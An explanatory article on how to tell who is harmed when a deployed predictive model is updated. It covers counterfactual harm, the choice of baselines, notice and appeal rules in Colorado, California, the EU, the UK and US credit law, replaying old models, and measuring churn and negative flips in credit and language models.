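# Can anyone identify who is harmed by a change to a deployed model?

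## What it means to say a model change harmed someone

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or an appointment, and they change those models while people depend on them. These *model changes* include retraining a model on newer data, replacing it, moving the cutoff score for a favorable decision, and editing the model's prompt. Some people end up better off after a change and others worse off. Rules that entitle the people left worse off to notice or an appeal seem to depend on someone being able to identify them.

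Suppose a lender with 10,000 applicants replaces its credit model. Each applicant gets a result from the new model and would have gotten one from the old model.

| | New model approves | New model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model approves** | 5,600 | 400 | 6,000 |
| **Old model refuses** | 500 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| **Total** | 6,100 | 3,900 | 10,000 |

The new model gives 900 people a different answer from the one the old model would have given them. For 400 of them the answer changes from yes to no, and these cases are called *adverse flips*. For the other 500 it changes from no to yes, so total approvals rise by only 100 and the change looks small in the totals.

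Calling the 400 applicants the people whom the change harmed combines three separate questions. Did the change alter the decision about an applicant? Did the altered decision make the applicant worse off? If something bad later happened to the applicant, such as an eviction, did the change cause it?

### Why a refusal is not yet a harm

Running an application through the old and new models shows whether the decision changed. Whether the applicant is worse off depends on what happens to them over the following months, and a refusal can turn out to be better for them. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2018), in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, studied first-time applicants for British payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive. Their data covered 2012 and 2013 and included the score cut-offs of eleven large lenders. Applicants just above a cut-off resemble those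 just below it in almost everything except their chance of getting the loan, so a difference in how the two groups fare afterwards is evidence of the loan's effect. Borrowers had slightly less financial trouble for two or three months. Six to twelve months after the loan, they were 31 percentage points more likely to miss a payment on another debt, and they exceeded their overdraft limits more often. On those measures, refusal was on average the better result for people near the cut-off.

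*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports contrasting results from a randomized trial in Nigeria, in which a digital lender approved half of the applicants whatever their credit score. The researchers surveyed 1,618 people after about three months. Automatic approval had raised subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly through lower depression scores, and had no large effect, good or bad, on income or spending. The first loans offered were about $3 to $35 and the follow-up was short, so the two studies need not conflict. Together, though, they make it unsafe to infer from a refusal alone whether it harmed or helped the applicant.

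Some applicants in the invented lender's 400 adverse flips lose a loan that would have kept a van on the road, while others avoid a debt on which they would have defaulted. The change also harms some of the 500 applicants whom only the new model approves, because they will take a loan they cannot repay.

Whether the change caused a particular bad event is a different question. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate it with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in the individual cases before the court. They failed to show the first for the lower doses, though the court was willing to consider it for the highest dose, and they failed to show the second in the two test cases. Dawid and Musio observe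 that the second is hard to show because, although we know that a woman took the drug and has diabetes, the link between the two is uncertain. An applicant whom the new model refused, and whose landlord evicted her six months later, is in the same position. Her answer to this question can also differ from her answer to the previous one, since the refusal may have caused the eviction but spared her a bankruptcy.

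### Two outcomes, of which one is visible

Statisticians put these questions in terms of *potential outcomes*. Choose a measure Y of how things went for an applicant: say Y = 1 if she has no debt in default a year after applying, and Y = 0 if she has. Write Y(0) for the value she would have under the old model and Y(1) for the value she would have under the new one. Her *individual treatment effect* is the difference:

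Y(1) − Y(0)

For a yes-or-no outcome, Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, distinguishes three possible effects on an applicant. An effect of −1 means that the change harms her, +1 means that it benefits her, and 0 means that it makes no difference, either because she would be fine under both models or because she would default under both. If the model affects applicants only by approving or rejecting them, the 9,100 people whose decision stays the same all have an effect of zero, and everyone harmed is among the 900 whose decision changes. This would not hold if the new model also set interest rates or credit limits. Who counts as harmed also depends on the choice of Y. Default after a year is a narrow measure, and it misses the harm to an applicant who pays every bill but loses a job because she has no car.

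The eviction question uses the same pair of values, but Y now records whether the applicant kept her home. The new model is in use and she has lost her home, so we already know that Y(1) = 0. The remaining question is whether Y(0) = 1. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) calls this *specific causation*.

Nobody can observe both values for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" and gave two examples. The first is a light switch. If you flick it on and off, you will believe you know what it does, provided you trust that nothing else about the room changed in between. The second is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. She cannot repeat that year on the standard programme, so her score under it never exists. The lender's decision is like the light switch, because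 an engineer can feed one stored application to both models and compare the answers. But the applicant, like the fourth grader, cannot repeat the year under the other model, so the outcome under that model never exists.

An experiment can still reveal the *average effect*, which is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all applicants. The mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, so

average effect = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0),

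and the two means on the right can come from different people. The lender assigns applicants to the two models at random, which keeps the groups comparable, and subtracts one group's average outcome from the other's. With unlimited data this fixes the average effect exactly; in the statisticians' term, the average effect is *identified*.

The average effect of a change doesn't show how many people it harmed. Suppose 150 applicants default because of the new model and 150 others avoid default because of it. The average effect is zero, just as it would be if the change had affected nobody. Kallus writes that such a change "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'"

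*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example in which the difference is starker. Half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Survival is 80 per cent under both, but treatment 1 kills nobody, while under treatment 2, in the paper's model, one patient in ten dies who would have lived without it. Doctors prefer treatment 1, but a trial that compares survival rates cannot distinguish the two. For the same reason, the lender's data will usually give only a range for the number of people harmed.

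Holland wrote that, for one individual, the average effect "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it" when effects vary a lot from person to person.

One response is to define harm as something an experiment can detect. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two definitions. *Counterfactual harm* happens when a person does worse than they would have done otherwise. *Interventionist harm* happens when the expected result is worse for people who share the person's relevant recorded features. They point out that a doctor who chooses either of two treatments with equal average results has met the usual standard of care, even though some patients would have done better on the other one. On the interventionist definition, the lender could find out whether a group such as self-employed applicants under thirty does worse on average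 because of the change, but not which of them would have had a better year under the old model. An applicant with a grievance is likely to be asking whether they are one of those people.

### Outcomes that depend on luck

The notation treats the unseen outcome as a settled fact about the applicant, which is doubtful for some outcomes. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a player who may swap a gun that kills one time in six for one that kills one time in seven. If each player's fate with each gun is fixed in advance, and the two fates are independent, then 6 players in 42 survive only because of the swap and 5 in 42 die only because of it. Someone who takes "first, do no harm" to mean that a death caused weighs twice as much as a life saved must turn down the safer gun, which is absurd. This conclusion no longer follows if the outcome is a matter of chance, because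 the swap then improves every player's odds of survival and there is no particular player it kills. Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with a snakebite antidote that fails people with one genetic condition and a replacement that fails slightly fewer people, who have a different condition. With the antidotes, people's genes determine who would be harmed by the switch before anyone is treated.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies by applying the same probabilities to a court's decision, where five-sixths of arrestees avoid rearrest after release without bail and six-sevenths avoid it after cash bail. Sticking with release no longer looks absurd in this case, so whether it makes sense to count such losers seems to depend on the decision at hand. *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* raises a more radical doubt, claiming that in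 most ordinary cases of harm there is no truth either way about whether the victim would otherwise have been better off.

Loan applicants probably fall between the roulette players and the snakebite patients. Whether an applicant defaults depends partly on lasting facts, such as a steady income, and partly on luck, such as whether her boiler breaks in January. To the extent that luck decides this, the new model changes her odds, and better records would not reveal what would have happened otherwise, because that outcome was never settled.

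### Compared with what?

Y(0) and Y(1) also require "the old model" and "the new model" to each refer to one specific model. Statisticians call this the assumption of no hidden versions of the treatment. If the lender keeps adjusting the approval threshold during the rollout, there are several new models, and an applicant may have a different outcome under each. A second assumption, *no interference*, is that one applicant's outcome does not depend on which model handles the others. It fails if the lender has a fixed sum to lend.

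Holland insisted that the effect of a cause "is always relative to another cause", and on the account that philosophers discuss most, harm is also relative to a baseline. In the standard wording, which Carlson (2018) sets out, an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been on balance better off had it not occurred. That leaves open what would have happened instead. The philosopher Alastair Norcross, whose view Eggleston (2025) describes and opposes in *Some Acts Really Harm*, uses his father's will as an example. The will leaves him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but as an undutiful son he deserved nothing. For Norcross, whether the will harmed him depends on which alternative is relevant in the conversation. Eggleston objects that a speaker could then truly say one day that an act harmed someone and truly deny it the next, with no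 new facts. The objection gives anyone drafting a rule a good reason to state the baseline in writing.

A real dispute over harm can depend entirely on which alternative the outcome is compared with. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hospital whose software reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do but misses one operable tumour, and the patient dies. Both sides may agree that a human would probably have caught it. The family compares the death with what a human reader would have achieved. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy are a fair comparison.

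The lender's change can be compared with at least three baselines: keeping the old model, using the best model the lender could have bought, and using no model, which for simplicity can mean no lending. Four applicants are enough to show how much the list of people harmed depends on the baseline.

| Applicant | Old model | New model | Best available model | A loan would | Harmed, against old model? | Against best model? | Against no lending? |
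|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | approves | refuses | refuses | help | yes | no | no |
| B | refuses | refuses | approves | help | no | yes | no |
| C | refuses | approves | refuses | hurt | yes | yes | yes |
| D | approves | approves | refuses | hurt | no | yes | yes |

If the baseline is no lending, a refused applicant can never count as harmed, since she is where she would have been anyway. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) discusses a similar case, in which Robin is worse off because Batman does not give him golf clubs, yet Batman has not harmed him. A lender might likewise say that it merely declined to do applicant A a favour. Richens and colleagues would treat this as a disagreement about the default action. The lender failed to benefit her if the default is to do nothing, but harmed her if the default is the old model, which would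 have approved her loan.

The natural baseline for judging whether a change harmed someone is the old model left as it was, because that comparison isolates the effect of what the operator did. But keeping the old model may not have been possible. If the supplier was about to withdraw it, the realistic alternative was some other replacement or a gap in lending.

Changing the baseline with every update creates another problem, which Sawant and Stensrud (2025) illustrate in *Counterfactual Harm* with three invented options for treating latent tuberculosis. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave at least as many patients better off as worse off. Weak antibiotics pass the same test against strong ones, yet they leave most patients worse off than no treatment would. This reversal requires outcomes with more than two grades, because with a yes-or-no outcome the test amounts to comparing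 averages. A lender that grades outcomes more finely and checks each new model only against the previous one could pass every check and still end up with a model that leaves more applicants worse off than better off compared with the original.

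## What current notice and appeal rules require an operator to identify

The main notice and appeal rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom apply to a decision about a person, usually an unfavorable one such as a refused loan. An operator can find these decisions in its own records without working out what the previous model would have decided. The rules therefore generally do not require it to identify the people whom a model change disadvantaged. But people who receive a notice will not learn from it whether the change contributed to their refusal.

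### Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is the newest of these laws and deals with model changes more directly than most. It replaced the state's 2024 AI Act and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, housing, education, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. A company that uses the technology for such decisions is a *deployer*, and one that supplies it is a *developer*.

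Before the decision, the deployer must give notice that it uses such technology, and a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has thirty days to describe the decision, explain what part the technology played and set out the person's rights. The Act calls such a decision an "adverse outcome", which includes refusing, ending or materially reducing a service. Prices or terms also count if they are materially worse than those the deployer offers to "similarly situated consumers" and are likely to restrict access.

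The person can then ask how to correct wrong data, but the right to correction doesn't cover scores or predictions. The person can also ask for the technology's name and version number, and for a human to reconsider the decision as far as is "commercially reasonable". An applicant who learns that version 4.2 was used to refuse her still doesn't know what the decision would have been under version 4.1. If she kept the details of an earlier decision, she can at most see that the version has changed.

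The Act covers model changes as "material updates", which are new versions or revisions, including changes to parameters and default settings, that a developer should know are likely to materially affect the technology's outputs. The developer must notify every deployer within a reasonable time, but nobody has to notify applicants. A lender that builds a model purely for its own use doesn't count as a developer, so it doesn't have to notify anyone when it retrains the model. Deployers must keep compliance records for three years. The Act gives version identifiers and changelogs as examples of what these records may include, but doesn't mention keeping a working copy of the old model.

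The Act comes closest to a causal question in defining the technology it covers. An output materially influences a decision only if it is more than a trivial factor and "affects the outcome". Read literally, this requires asking what a loan officer would have decided without the score. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) avoids that question with a presumption. A score or recommendation counts as influential if it concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome. The deployer can rebut this by showing, for instance, that the officer independently reviewed substantial other information.

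In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation", because it also covers a reviewer who reaches the same answer as the machine on independent grounds. That is true of the trigger on its own. But the deployer can find out how its staff reached a decision and the applicant usually can't, which is a good reason to make the deployer produce the evidence. The comparison is with a decision made without the output, so even if a lender proved that its officer would have refused the applicant anyway, that wouldn't show what the old model would have recommended.

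The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed on 11 August, would also require a deployer that corrects someone's data to redo the decision with the correct data if the person asks for reconsideration. The draft doesn't specify which version of the model to use if it has changed since the first decision. If the old model refused an applicant because of an error in her file, the new model might therefore make the second decision.

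Under the same draft, what a human reviewer does depends on what might have gone wrong. If the technology may have malfunctioned, the reviewer may have it fixed and the decision made again. If it may have considered the wrong factors or lacked important information, the reviewer would probably look at the person's own evidence. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store card and she asks for a review. The reviewer finds that the technology worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This is discouraging for anyone among the invented lender's 400 adverse flips, because a new model that refuses people under a stricter cutoff is also working properly. The Department has since revised the draft, so the final rules may not include this example.

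### Where the Colorado rules stand

The revised draft came out on 6 October, and the Department held a public hearing on 26 October. EPIC, a privacy organization, testified there and joined two other consumer groups in asking for stronger rules. The Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, says the office must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027. Crenshaw reports that the October draft keeps that date and the presumption of influence, and that a cover letter says enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

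Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's notice and appeal duties. Until 2030, the office must first give a company 60 days to cure a violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The Act limits this to violations the attorney general thinks the company can cure, and excludes knowing or repeated ones.

A lawsuit could still cause delay. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 Act. The Justice Department sided with xAI, its first intervention in a case against state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* records that the court let the department join on 24 April. Colorado and xAI then jointly asked for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted it. This stopped the attorney general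 from enforcing the 2024 Act, according to the National Law Review.

HR Dive (2026) reports that the order gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction or amend its complaint after Colorado adopted implementing rules or a replacement law. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case might delay the new Act. Much of xAI's complaint was about the old Act's algorithmic discrimination provisions. The new Act has no general duty to prevent such discrimination, so xAI would need at least some new arguments. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the new Act's starting date in *A view from DC*, a comparison of state rules written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

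### California

California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day. They are based on the state's Consumer Privacy Act and, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, cover less technology than Colorado's law. They apply only to a business that meets one of three size or data thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and uses technology to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

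Before making any decision, and no later than when it collects people's data, the business must tell them what kind of output the technology produces, which categories of data affect that output, and what happens to those who opt out. All 10,000 of the invented lender's applicants would get this notice, including the 6,100 whom the new model later approves. If the old and new models used the same categories of data in the same way, the lender could probably keep the same wording after the switch.

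A person can ask how the technology processed their information and what it produced. The business must also, with some exceptions, offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An applicant who opts out goes through whatever alternative process the business provides, which need not be the old model. Many loan applicants would have none of these rights, because the California statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law.

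### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, whether or not the decision is unfavorable. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

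The rule can also apply to the company that produces a score. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 when a lender draws strongly on it to decide whether to lend. An agency that retrains its scoring model may therefore be changing decisions in the legal sense, even though the lenders are the ones who refuse the loans.

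The same court came close to requiring a counterfactual in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. It suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. A company can work that out by rerunning the same model with different customer details, but to find an adverse flip it would have to run the old and new models on the same details.

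The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. They remove the general restriction on automated decisions, except for decisions based on especially sensitive data, but keep safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The organization must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in the EU, these safeguards apply to approvals as well as refusals.

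Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help. It applies when a company relies on one of the Act's listed high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Because their own view of the harm is enough, they don't have to show that a different system would have treated them better. Article 86 doesn't itself provide an appeal.

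It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission originally proposed postponing the part of the Act that defines them. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had meant to.

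### Credit decisions in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to notify applicants of an *adverse action*, such as refusing credit on substantially the terms requested. The lender must generally send the notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. If the lender instead offers a smaller or more expensive loan and the applicant accepts, there is no adverse action, even if the old model would have led to better terms. Regulation B itself gives a refused applicant no right of appeal.

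The official commentary on the regulation describes ways to pick the reasons. For example, a lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Both methods compare people under a single model, so the reasons can be accurate without showing whether a change of model affected the decision. Suppose a new model gives more weight to time in a job, and it refuses two applicants who have each been in their jobs for fourteen months. The old model would have approved the first but refused the second over a missed payment, which the new model ignores. Both could get a letter giving "length of employment" as the reason.

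Colorado lets a creditor rely on its federal notice if that notice also meets the state's requirements. Under the August draft, the creditor would have to add instructions for finding out about the technology, correcting data and asking for human review.

Regulation B has a separate rule for existing accounts. Ending an account or changing its terms unfavorably is an adverse action only if the change "does not affect all or substantially all of a class of the creditor's accounts". Excluding broader changes has some logic, since a change that applies to everyone has no individual reason behind it. But suppose a bank uses a new model to reset the limits on 10,000 credit cards of the same kind. If it cuts 400 of the limits, those customers are entitled to reasons, but if it cuts all 10,000, this rule entitles none of them to reasons, even though the bank could name every one.

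A lender can't define a class however it likes. In the commentary's example, a creditor takes adverse action if it closes accounts with low limits, say under $400, and keeps the rest open, even though it closes every low-limit account. A bank that cut the limit of everyone below a new score threshold would therefore have trouble claiming the exclusion.

For existing customers, the rules apply when their terms change. An operator can easily observe that change, but the new model may not have caused it. A customer whose credit limit falls the week after the switch may also have missed two payments that month, and the old model might have cut the limit just as far.

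| Rule | What triggers notice | Who receives it | What the person may challenge | Must anyone show what another model would have decided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Planned use of the technology; then an adverse outcome | Everyone, by public posting; then the person refused or given worse terms | Wrong data; the decision, through human review where commercially reasonable | No |
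| California regulations | Collection of data for an automated decision | Everyone whose data the business will use this way | Use of the technology, by opting out, or the decision, by human appeal | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 and related articles | Solely automated decision with significant effects | The person concerned, whatever the result | The decision, through human intervention | No |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The person concerned, whatever the result | The decision, through human intervention | No |
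| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Request from someone who considers the decision's effect adverse | The person who asks | Nothing under this article, which gives only an explanation | No |
| US Regulation B | Refusal of credit, or an unfavorable account change that spares much of the class | The applicant or account holder | Nothing under this regulation, which gives only reasons | No |

### What the refused applicants would learn

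Under Colorado's Act or Regulation B, the invented lender would notify all 3,900 applicants whom the new model refused. Only about one in ten of them, the 400 adverse flips, lost an approval because of the change. The lender doesn't have to identify those 400, and its letters wouldn't tell applicants whether they are among them.

Notifying everyone has the advantage of reaching all 400 without any analysis. An applicant can ask for a correction or a review without proving that the old model would have approved her, which she has no way of doing. But she can't decide whether to complain about the change itself, because she doesn't know that it affected her.

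These notices also don't reach applicants whom the change harms by approving them for a loan they can't repay, because neither Colorado's Act nor Regulation B treats an approval on the requested terms as adverse. The EU and UK rules would let those applicants contest an automated approval, but few people challenge a loan they asked for, and the decision may be a year old by the time they fall behind on payments.

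### When the law does need a comparison

A claim for damages is different because the claimant has to connect a loss to something the operator did wrong. Article 82 of the GDPR provides compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, and the Court of Justice requires a causal link between the two. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets an applicant recover actual damages. Colorado's new Act creates no private right to sue but preserves existing claims under discrimination, consumer protection and product liability law. In a discrimination case, the Act divides fault between developer and deployer, and a developer is liable only to the extent its technology materially influenced the decision.

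Even then, the old model is not automatically the baseline. None of these rules makes replacing a model unlawful by itself, so the applicant has to identify some other breach and ask what would have happened without it. If the lender failed to send a required notice, she must show that the notice would have made a difference, for example because she would have asked for a review and the reviewer would have approved her. If the new model discriminates unlawfully, the natural comparison is with a lawful way of making the decision, which may not be the old model, since it might have discriminated too.

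A duty to correct past decisions would require comparisons for many people at once. Colorado's draft rules require a comparison only for an individual applicant who has her data corrected and asks for reconsideration, and that comparison is between the wrong data and the corrected data. None of the rules in the table requires an operator to review its earlier decisions whenever it changes a model. Colorado's Act also doesn't specify whether a company that uses its 60 days to cure a violation must reopen decisions it has already made.

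Suppose a court found the invented lender's new model defective and ordered it to make an offer to everyone the old model would have approved. The 3,900 refusal letters would give the lender a list of people to check, but they wouldn't show which 400 qualified. The lender would need the applicants' original data and a working copy of the old model to identify them.

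## Running the old and new models on the same person's data

If a court ordered the invented lender to find everyone the old model would have approved, the lender could calculate the answer. Most credit models are fixed rules that give the same application the same score every time, so running the old model now shows how it would have scored people it never assessed. *Replay* means running the old and new models on the same stored application and comparing the results. It takes four steps.

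1. Before the switch, the lender freezes everything that turned an application into a decision. Besides the model itself, this includes the cutoff score and the preprocessing, which is the code that prepares the data, for example by filling in a blank income field with a typical value.
2. From then on, the lender stores each applicant's inputs as they stood on the day of the decision. These include the credit report, which may look different a month later.
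3. It tests the frozen copy on applications from before the switch. If the copy doesn't reproduce the decisions in the lender's records, some part of the old system is missing.
4. It runs both models on all 10,000 sets of inputs and compares the answers.

The lender can use the comparison to name the 400 people whom the old model would have approved and the new model refused. The list has no margin of error, because the lender has computed what each person's decision would have been. The lender can also run the new model alongside the old one before the switch, without acting on its outputs, to find out what kind of applicant it is about to start refusing.

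### Where replay fails

Replay needs every input that the old model used. A lender might drop the question about how long applicants have lived at their address because the new model ignores it. The old model then can't score the new applications directly, but the lender can run it with every plausible answer. If the old model approves an applicant with every answer and the new model refused her, she is an adverse flip. If the old model's decision depends on the missing answer, her case is undetermined, and the lender should record it that way. Filling the gap with an average value would misclassify some applicants.

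People also change their inputs in response to a model. Suppose an applicant hears that the new model penalizes large card balances, so she spends her savings on paying off her card before she applies. Replay gives the old model's answer to the application she sent. Under the old model, she would have applied with a large balance and some savings, but the lender doesn't have that application. Someone who heard about the new model and decided not to apply has left no inputs to replay.

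The operator's own decisions can also change a person's data and hide harm from a later replay. If a bank's new model cuts a customer's card limit in March, her balance takes up more of her limit in June, and the old model might then refuse her too. If so, a replay in June would show no adverse flip, even though she would have kept her limit and might have passed without the model change. Replay is therefore most reliable for a person's first decision after the switch.

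Replay is less conclusive when a person makes the final decision. Suppose a loan officer saw a new-model score of 580 and refused the applicant, and replay shows that the old model would have scored her at 640, above a cutoff of 620. Had the officer seen the 640, they might have approved her, or still refused her because of a gap in her employment history. Replay recovers the old model's recommendation but not how the officer would have responded to it. The lender can make a good guess if officers nearly always follow the score. Several of the rules on notice and appeal encourage human involvement for good reasons, but the more independently reviewers think, the harder it is to tell whether a change of model altered the decision about a particular person.

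Finally, there may be several old models. Suppose the lender introduced version 4.0 in January, 4.1 in April and 4.2 in July. An August applicant whom 4.0 would have approved, but whom both later versions refuse, is not an adverse flip of the July update, because 4.1 would already have refused her. She is an adverse flip if 4.2 is compared with 4.0. If the lender has kept all three versions, it can compute every comparison, but it can't tell from the results which one counts.

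The choice is harder if the old model retrained itself every night, because "the old model left as it was" could mean either its last copy before the switch or a version that kept retraining. Reconstructing that retraining would require repayment data on the borrowers the old model would have approved, but after the switch the lender has data only on people the new model approved. When the supply is limited, as with donor kidneys, one person's result also depends on everyone else's scores, so the operator has to rerun the whole queue.

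### Flips and churn

Machine-learning researchers were measuring changes of this kind in image recognition by 2020. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, used the term *negative flip* for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. For N test cases with inputs x and correct answers y, they defined

negative flip rate = (number of cases with old(x) = y and new(x) ≠ y) ÷ N.

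*Predictive churn* ignores the correct answer and counts every change:

churn = (number of cases with old(x) ≠ new(x)) ÷ N.

The invented lender's churn is 900 ÷ 10,000, or 9 percent. Its negative flip rate is harder to find, because whether a credit decision was right depends on whether the applicant would repay. Each of the 400 adverse flips is a negative flip if the applicant would have repaid, and a corrected mistake if the applicant would have defaulted. Approvals that only the new model makes, of which there are 500, are also negative flips if the applicant goes on to default. The lender will eventually find out about these defaults because it made the loans. It won't find out which of the 400 would have repaid, so its list of negative flips will always be incomplete, even though it can list every adverse flip.

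A change in accuracy is a poor guide to churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of replacing a model that is right 90 percent of the time with one that is right 91 percent of the time. If the new model keeps every correct answer, churn is 1 percent. If the two models make their mistakes on entirely different cases, churn is 10 + 9 = 19 percent, and 9 percent of all cases go from right to wrong.

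Real updates fall between these extremes, and even retraining an unchanged design changes some answers. Yan and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks that had the same design and training images but started training from different random numbers. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the test images. If those differences split evenly between gains and losses, swapping one network for the other would turn about 5.2 percent of the answers from right to wrong. Replacing AlexNet, an early and much weaker network, with a network of this same design cut errors substantially but still turned about 3 percent of the answers from right to wrong.

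Equally accurate models disagree about individuals because training minimizes average error, and many different models can reach nearly the same average. Researchers call these models the *Rashomon set*. Almost all of them give the same answer in a clear case, such as an applicant with a high income and no debts. When a case is borderline, the training data don't strongly support either answer, so the result can depend on the random starting point of training or on a few extra records.

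Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the cases on which models of nearly equal accuracy disagree often include most of the cases that change after an update. An operator can therefore look for unstable cases before it has a new model. The lender could train twenty versions of its model, all about equally accurate, and see which applicants get different answers. If these include some of the 400 people with adverse flips, an equally accurate model from another training run would have approved those people and refused others.

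Work on language models followed. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found negative flips in updates such as the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two generations of Meta's open model, and proposed a training method to reduce them. They also argued that a change from one wrong answer to another wrong answer matters, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. For summaries and other free text, which are rarely simply right or wrong, they gave each output a score S for its similarity to a reference text y and took the difference:

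D(x) = S(new(x), y) − S(old(x), y).

Any negative D counts as a regression, however small. A summary that swaps one good phrase for another can therefore count as worse, and the number of regressions depends heavily on which score is used.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

An operator who could predict negative flips could send the risky cases to a human or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for a signal that predicts these flips in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Their study appeared in August and covers five updates, each within a single model family: Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, Qwen 2 to 2.5, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated a sixth, Llama 2 to 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger than the old one. All the models have published weights and are small (7 to 9 billion parameters),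 and the newest dates from April 2025.

Each model answered six sets of test questions once, always choosing the most probable next word so that its answers were repeatable. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams, GSM8K and MATH contain math problems, and HumanEval and MBPP require short programs. Sheng and Lu calculated the negative flip rate as a share of the questions the old model got right, whereas Yan and colleagues had divided by all questions. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, 365 answers on MMLU-Pro went from right to wrong, which is 29.3 percent of the old model's 1,245 correct answers but 12.2 percent of all 3,000 questions.

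| Test | Questions | Old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong, across the five updates | How well the new model's confidence ranked the flips (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3,000 | 24.7–29.3% | 0.82–0.85 |
| GPQA | 448 | 29.4–47.2% | 0.65–0.74 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.6–23.6% | 0.62–0.78 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 5.2–55.2% | 0.57–0.68 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 10.4–25.4% | 0.42–0.80 |
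| MBPP | 500 | 10.1–14.0% | 0.62–0.79 |

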